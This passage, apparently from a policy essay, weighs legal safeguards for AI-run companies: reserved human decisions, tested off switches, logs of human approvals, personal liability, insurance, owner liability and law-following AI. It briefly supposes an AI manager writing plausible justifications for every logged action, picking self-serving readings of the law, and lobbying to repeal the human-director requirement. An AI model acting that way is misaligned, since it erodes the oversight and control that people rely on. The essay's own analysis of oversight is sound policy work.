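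A legislature could also reserve certain decisions for humans, so that nothing happens until a person acts. The human can then stop the system, which was the third question, without having to notice anything or intervene. Cassim's proposal for South Africa would reserve nearly every decision. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as one response to gradual loss of control.

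A short list seems more workable than a long one. It might include spending above a fixed sum, dismissals, political donations, and any change to the AI system's goals or limits, all of which are rare enough for one person to consider properly. Including spending and dismissals would cover ordinary harm to suppliers and workers, but donations and changes to the AI system matter more for keeping institutions under human control, because they affect how the company influences the state and whether anyone can still correct the system.

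The main drawback of a list of decisions reserved for a human is delay, which firms will notice most where rivals in other countries have no such list. Firms can evade the list most easily by splitting a large contract into several that fall just under the limit. A human can also approve reserved decisions without thinking about them, as can happen under any rule that requires a signature.

European data protection law has had to deal with that second problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Companies could try to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm the software's recommendation. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself such a decision if the lender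 "draws strongly" on it. In British law, the test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Both tests depend on what the human contributed, unlike most of the director rules. The tests are also harder to apply, because a court has to find out how someone reached a decision.

The power to stop a system is of little use unless somebody has tested it, and Delaware's draft bill does not require a test. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. British financial regulators' rules on operational resilience are a more demanding model. Firms must identify their important services, decide how long each could be out of action, and test whether they could recover in time from a severe disruption.

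A legislature could apply the same idea to AI managers by requiring a company to switch its system off for one week a year and keep supplying its customers. Andon Market would currently fail, because its employee couldn't take payment while Luna was offline. To pass, a company would have to employ people who still knew how to do the work, or be able to call on them quickly. That would be expensive, but it would do more than any other part of a stronger rule to preserve the dependence on human labour that Kulveit and colleagues consider so important. A firm could choose its quietest week for the test, or switch to a second AI system. A second system would protect well against a technical fault but leave the humans as dispensable as before, so the rule would have to say whether a company could use one to pass.

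### Records and personal liability

Records help the human know what the system has done, and later help a regulator find out what the human did. At present a director can be better off without them, as the Star Entertainment case in Australia showed. If a rule presumed that unrecorded supervision had not happened, directors would be worse off without records.

Delaware's draft would require the AI agent to keep a signed log of all its actions. This is easy to do, but the log would be far longer than anyone will read, and an AI system can write a plausible reason for every entry. A log of the human's actions would be more informative. If a regulator could see that a manager had approved 400 contracts in 20 minutes and had not rejected one in a year, it would not need to prove what the manager was thinking. Managers could leave documents open on the screen while they did something else, but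 faking six hours of reading a day would take nearly as much effort as doing it.

The Senior Managers Regime and Ohio's HB 469 both use personal liability, in different forms, to determine what the human stands to lose. The FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees, or to insure against them, so an AI-run company could not treat its director's liability as a business expense. Abarca's £81,620 fine was about 0.17% of TSB's, but he could not pass it on to the bank.

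Liability makes good managers harder to recruit. Several firms told the Treasury that Britain's rules on individual accountability put off international candidates, particularly those from the United States. People who understand AI systems well have plenty of other offers, so a company might end up with a manager who accepts the risk because they don't understand it. It can also hire someone with no savings or career to lose. Requiring a regulator to approve the manager makes such hires harder, which is a reason to keep that requirement for AI-run firms. Liability can also leave the manager taking blame that belongs to the people who built and chose the system, so a legislature should impose it only on managers who have the time, records and powers described above.

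Of these parts, the tested off switch and the short list of reserved decisions seem the most valuable, because they work even if the human isn't very good at spotting faults. With only caps and competence tests, the human would be well informed but have no real control.

### Whether rules for single firms can protect a whole economy

These rules all apply to one firm at a time, but gradual loss of control depends on the combined effect of all firms. Humans can lose control even if every firm obeys the rules.

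The United Kingdom has more than five million registered companies and about 34 million people in work. If every company had to employ one full-time human director and nobody else, there would be about one job for every six people now in work. The real number would be lower, because many companies are dormant and many people direct several. Human directors would keep the legal power to decide, but most people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Annual shutdown tests would preserve more jobs, since firms would need staff who could take over, but still far fewer than exist now.

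Firms can also fail together. If a hundred lenders use the same model, each manager may find its decisions sensible, while the lenders all turn away the same borrowers or sell the same assets on the same day. Checks inside one firm would not reveal this. The Treasury Committee wanted regulators to run AI-specific stress tests on the financial system. It also wanted the big AI and cloud suppliers brought under the critical third parties regime, which lets regulators supervise suppliers that many financial firms depend on, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. Such measures suit the problem better than duties on individual managers, but so far they exist only for finance.

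The Mills Review recommends that the FCA, too, use AI in authorisation, supervision and enforcement. According to Aveni, the review expects that AI agents at the FCA will eventually sort and test what firms submit, and exchange information directly with the firms' own agents. The FCA may have little choice, because human inspectors can't keep up with firms that make millions of decisions a day. But a senior manager might then sign a report that an AI system wrote, and another AI system at the FCA might accept it. The firm would satisfy every rule about named humans, and the FCA would also have a human in charge, even if no person had checked the report.

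Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and spending part of the money to support human participation in important sectors. This would counteract the incentive to replace people, which the Senior Managers Regime does not address. But the tax would be much harder to keep in place than the regime, because jurisdictions compete for companies and their taxes.

### Insurance, owners and law-abiding software

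Some aims of a natural-person requirement might be easier to achieve without one. Compulsory insurance would protect the people an AI-run company injures better than most figureheads could. Insurers have their own money at risk, see claims from thousands of firms, and can refuse to cover a system that has no spending limits or off switch. Insurance could also give a small company access to expertise it could never afford to hire.

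However, insurance works best when losses are independent, and a fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week. Insurers might respond by excluding AI or capping what they pay. They also have no reason to care who controls a company as long as it causes few claims. If firms with no humans in them turned out to be the safest, insurers would charge them less.

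Owner liability would put the cost on the people who profit. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay for the harm their company does to strangers, in proportion to their shares, even if they owe more than they invested. In an AI-run company, this rule would cover Martin, the owner who writes the system's instructions while Helen signs. It suits closely held companies well, because the owner chose the system and can usually turn it off. Owner liability therefore does well on three of the four questions. The fourth is what the owner can know, and liability gives them a strong reason to find out more.

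Making owners liable would do less at a large listed company, where thousands of shareholders each own a tiny part and none can supervise the company. It would also discourage some useful investment. Owners could avoid liability by holding their shares through a company with no assets, so the law would have to trace liability through that company to a human. It would not work against Bayern's memberless LLC or Milei's non-human corporation, because they have no owner.

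The third alternative is to build AI systems that obey the law, as Gervais and Nay propose. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, because laws have always depended partly on human subordinates who refuse to break them. This approach is attractive because it applies to all 10,000 decisions a day, including those no human will read, and to companies whose human director is a figurehead.

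It needs somebody to verify that a system actually obeys, which nobody can yet do with confidence. Much of the law also consists of standards such as "reasonable care", on which competent lawyers disagree, and an AI system that served its owner would tend to pick the reading that suited the owner. Above all, Kulveit and colleagues worry about a process that could be entirely legal. An AI manager that never broke a law could still replace all of its company's employees and hire lobbyists to get the natural-person requirement repealed.
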